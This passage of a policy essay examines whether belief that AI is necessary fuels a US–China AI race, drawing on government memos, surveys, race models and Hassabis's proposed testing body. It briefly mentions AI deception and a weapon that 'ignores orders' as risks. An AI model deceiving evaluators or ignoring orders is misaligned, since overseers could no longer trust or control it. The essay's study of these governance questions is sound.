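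The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states that the mission aims to double the productivity of American research. A doubling would make up for about 13 years of decline at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured. The order and the plan come close to claiming that AI is necessary, but neither states that only AI could solve these problems.

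A January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, tells American forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also tells officials to aim to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The memo doesn't define "imperfect alignment", which could cover anything from a clumsy chatbot to a weapon that ignores orders. The reason it gives is a military race with adversaries, and it doesn't mention unsolved problems. This shows that a government can decide to accept more risk because of rivalry alone.

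### The story of a race with China

A government may also speed up because it wrongly believes there is a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh assessed the dangers of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. They warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or raise the risk of conflict.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage distorts reality and could also come true because people believe it. In his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he adds that American companies are.

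Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. China's latest five-year plan mentions AGI only as something to explore. The Chinese company Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. A government could also keep its most ambitious project out of its published plans, though Transformer found no sign of the concentrated computing power such a project would need.

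In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, describe how belief in a race could create one. When one country invests more to protect itself, the other sees a threat and does the same, and each round of spending makes the competition seem urgent. They also doubt that moving faster gives a lasting lead. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked.

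This literature is mostly about the belief that America must be first. If China is not racing, the main argument for being first is much weaker, but someone who thinks the world can't wait for AI would still want to hurry.

### What surveys and experiments can tell

An experiment could test how much each belief matters. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about 2,000 Americans to consider an AI arms race with China. They randomly assigned people to read different further arguments about rivalry and its dangers, or none. Most of the arguments had little effect, but reading about the dangers of an arms race made people about a quarter less likely to agree that the United States should invest more in military AI. None of the arguments claimed that the world needs AI to solve its problems.

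*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied attitudes to AI regulation in seven countries using a conjoint experiment, in which people judged policies whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety held in every country. This suggests that voters are not the main source of pressure to race, but it doesn't show how they would respond if told that people would die because of a slowdown.

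*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses European survey data to examine how beliefs about AI's benefits relate to other attitudes. The belief that AI will make life easier had the strongest link to seeing AI as an opportunity. Support for legal rules was more closely linked to whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if the belief changed.

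None of these studies isolates the effect of the claim that only AI can solve certain problems in time. A better experiment would give everyone the same information about China, present that claim to a random half, and then ask everyone whether they would support a slowdown that both countries could verify. Officials and AI researchers would make better subjects than the general public because they have more influence over how fast AI is developed.

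### How the belief can favour caution

A person who expects enormous benefits from AI also has more to lose if it goes wrong. In the race model, suppose winning is worth 1 to the winner alone, in profit or power, while a successful AI brings every team benefits worth another 3. A team that loses to a rival whose AI succeeds still gets 3 of the 4 it would have had by winning, so its enmity is 0.25 instead of 1. With two teams that know nobody's capability and *μ* at 0.4, this lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 80 percent to 20 percent. This calculation follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formula, but they didn't make it themselves.

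The race model and the two-developer game give opposite results because only the game includes the harm from delay. People are more careful when the benefits are large and shared, but they hurry when waiting is very harmful. Someone who accepts that only advanced AI can close the gap may feel both effects, and which one is stronger depends on how long caution would take.

Hassabis feels both. In the interview in which he wished for the cavalry, he told Perrigo that he was kept awake by the need for standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the final steps towards artificial general intelligence. Two months earlier, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he had said that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep AI safe. He wanted international rules because nations would otherwise compete.

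TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* describes a more detailed proposal that Hassabis made in 2026. He wants a standards body led by the United States, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the government could later make approval compulsory in the United States. The body would test models for dangers such as deception and the ability to help with biological weapons, and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became severe.

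A 30-day review is compatible with even an urgent form of the belief. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, waiting 30 days means people lose about 0.2 percent of what they hope to gain, so the review is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. At Stern's background risk, a cut of less than 0.01 percentage points would be enough. A slowdown of several years would be harder for a believer to accept.

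His record also shows the limits of individual caution. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he got it to promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google has since dropped that promise and sells AI services to armed forces. He defended the change to Perrigo by saying the world had become more dangerous and democratic values might not win. DeepMind has stayed in the race, though if a cautious company dropped out alone, it might only leave the race to less careful rivals.

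### Reason or excuse

Companies would probably be building AI quickly even if none of their leaders accepted the necessity claim. In the two-developer game, both developers go fast even when delay does no harm, so fast development is not evidence that anyone believes the world needs advanced AI.

Talk of a race often seems to serve other ends. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build advanced AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic's Amodei has called for tighter controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.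 *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms deliberately use the language of national security to resist regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar complaint, that many people who promote the race stand to profit from it.

Arbel and Tokson write that a race puts real pressure on AI companies or gives them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Even if the race is only an excuse, a legislator who believes the excuse may vote against a safety law.

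The belief better explains how the race began. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had worked on AI his whole life because he expected it to be the most beneficial technology ever invented, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, when there was little prospect of quick profit. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since then, profit and rivalry have become strong enough to keep the companies going without the belief. It probably matters most when companies or governments get a serious chance to slow down together, because it could lead them to refuse.

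A court order that bound all the leading American companies would stop any one of them from going fast while the others waited. Companies that race only because of one another might privately welcome it, while those whose leaders think delay would be disastrous would fight it. But the order would not bind Chinese developers, so even a company that wanted to slow down could argue that America would fall behind.
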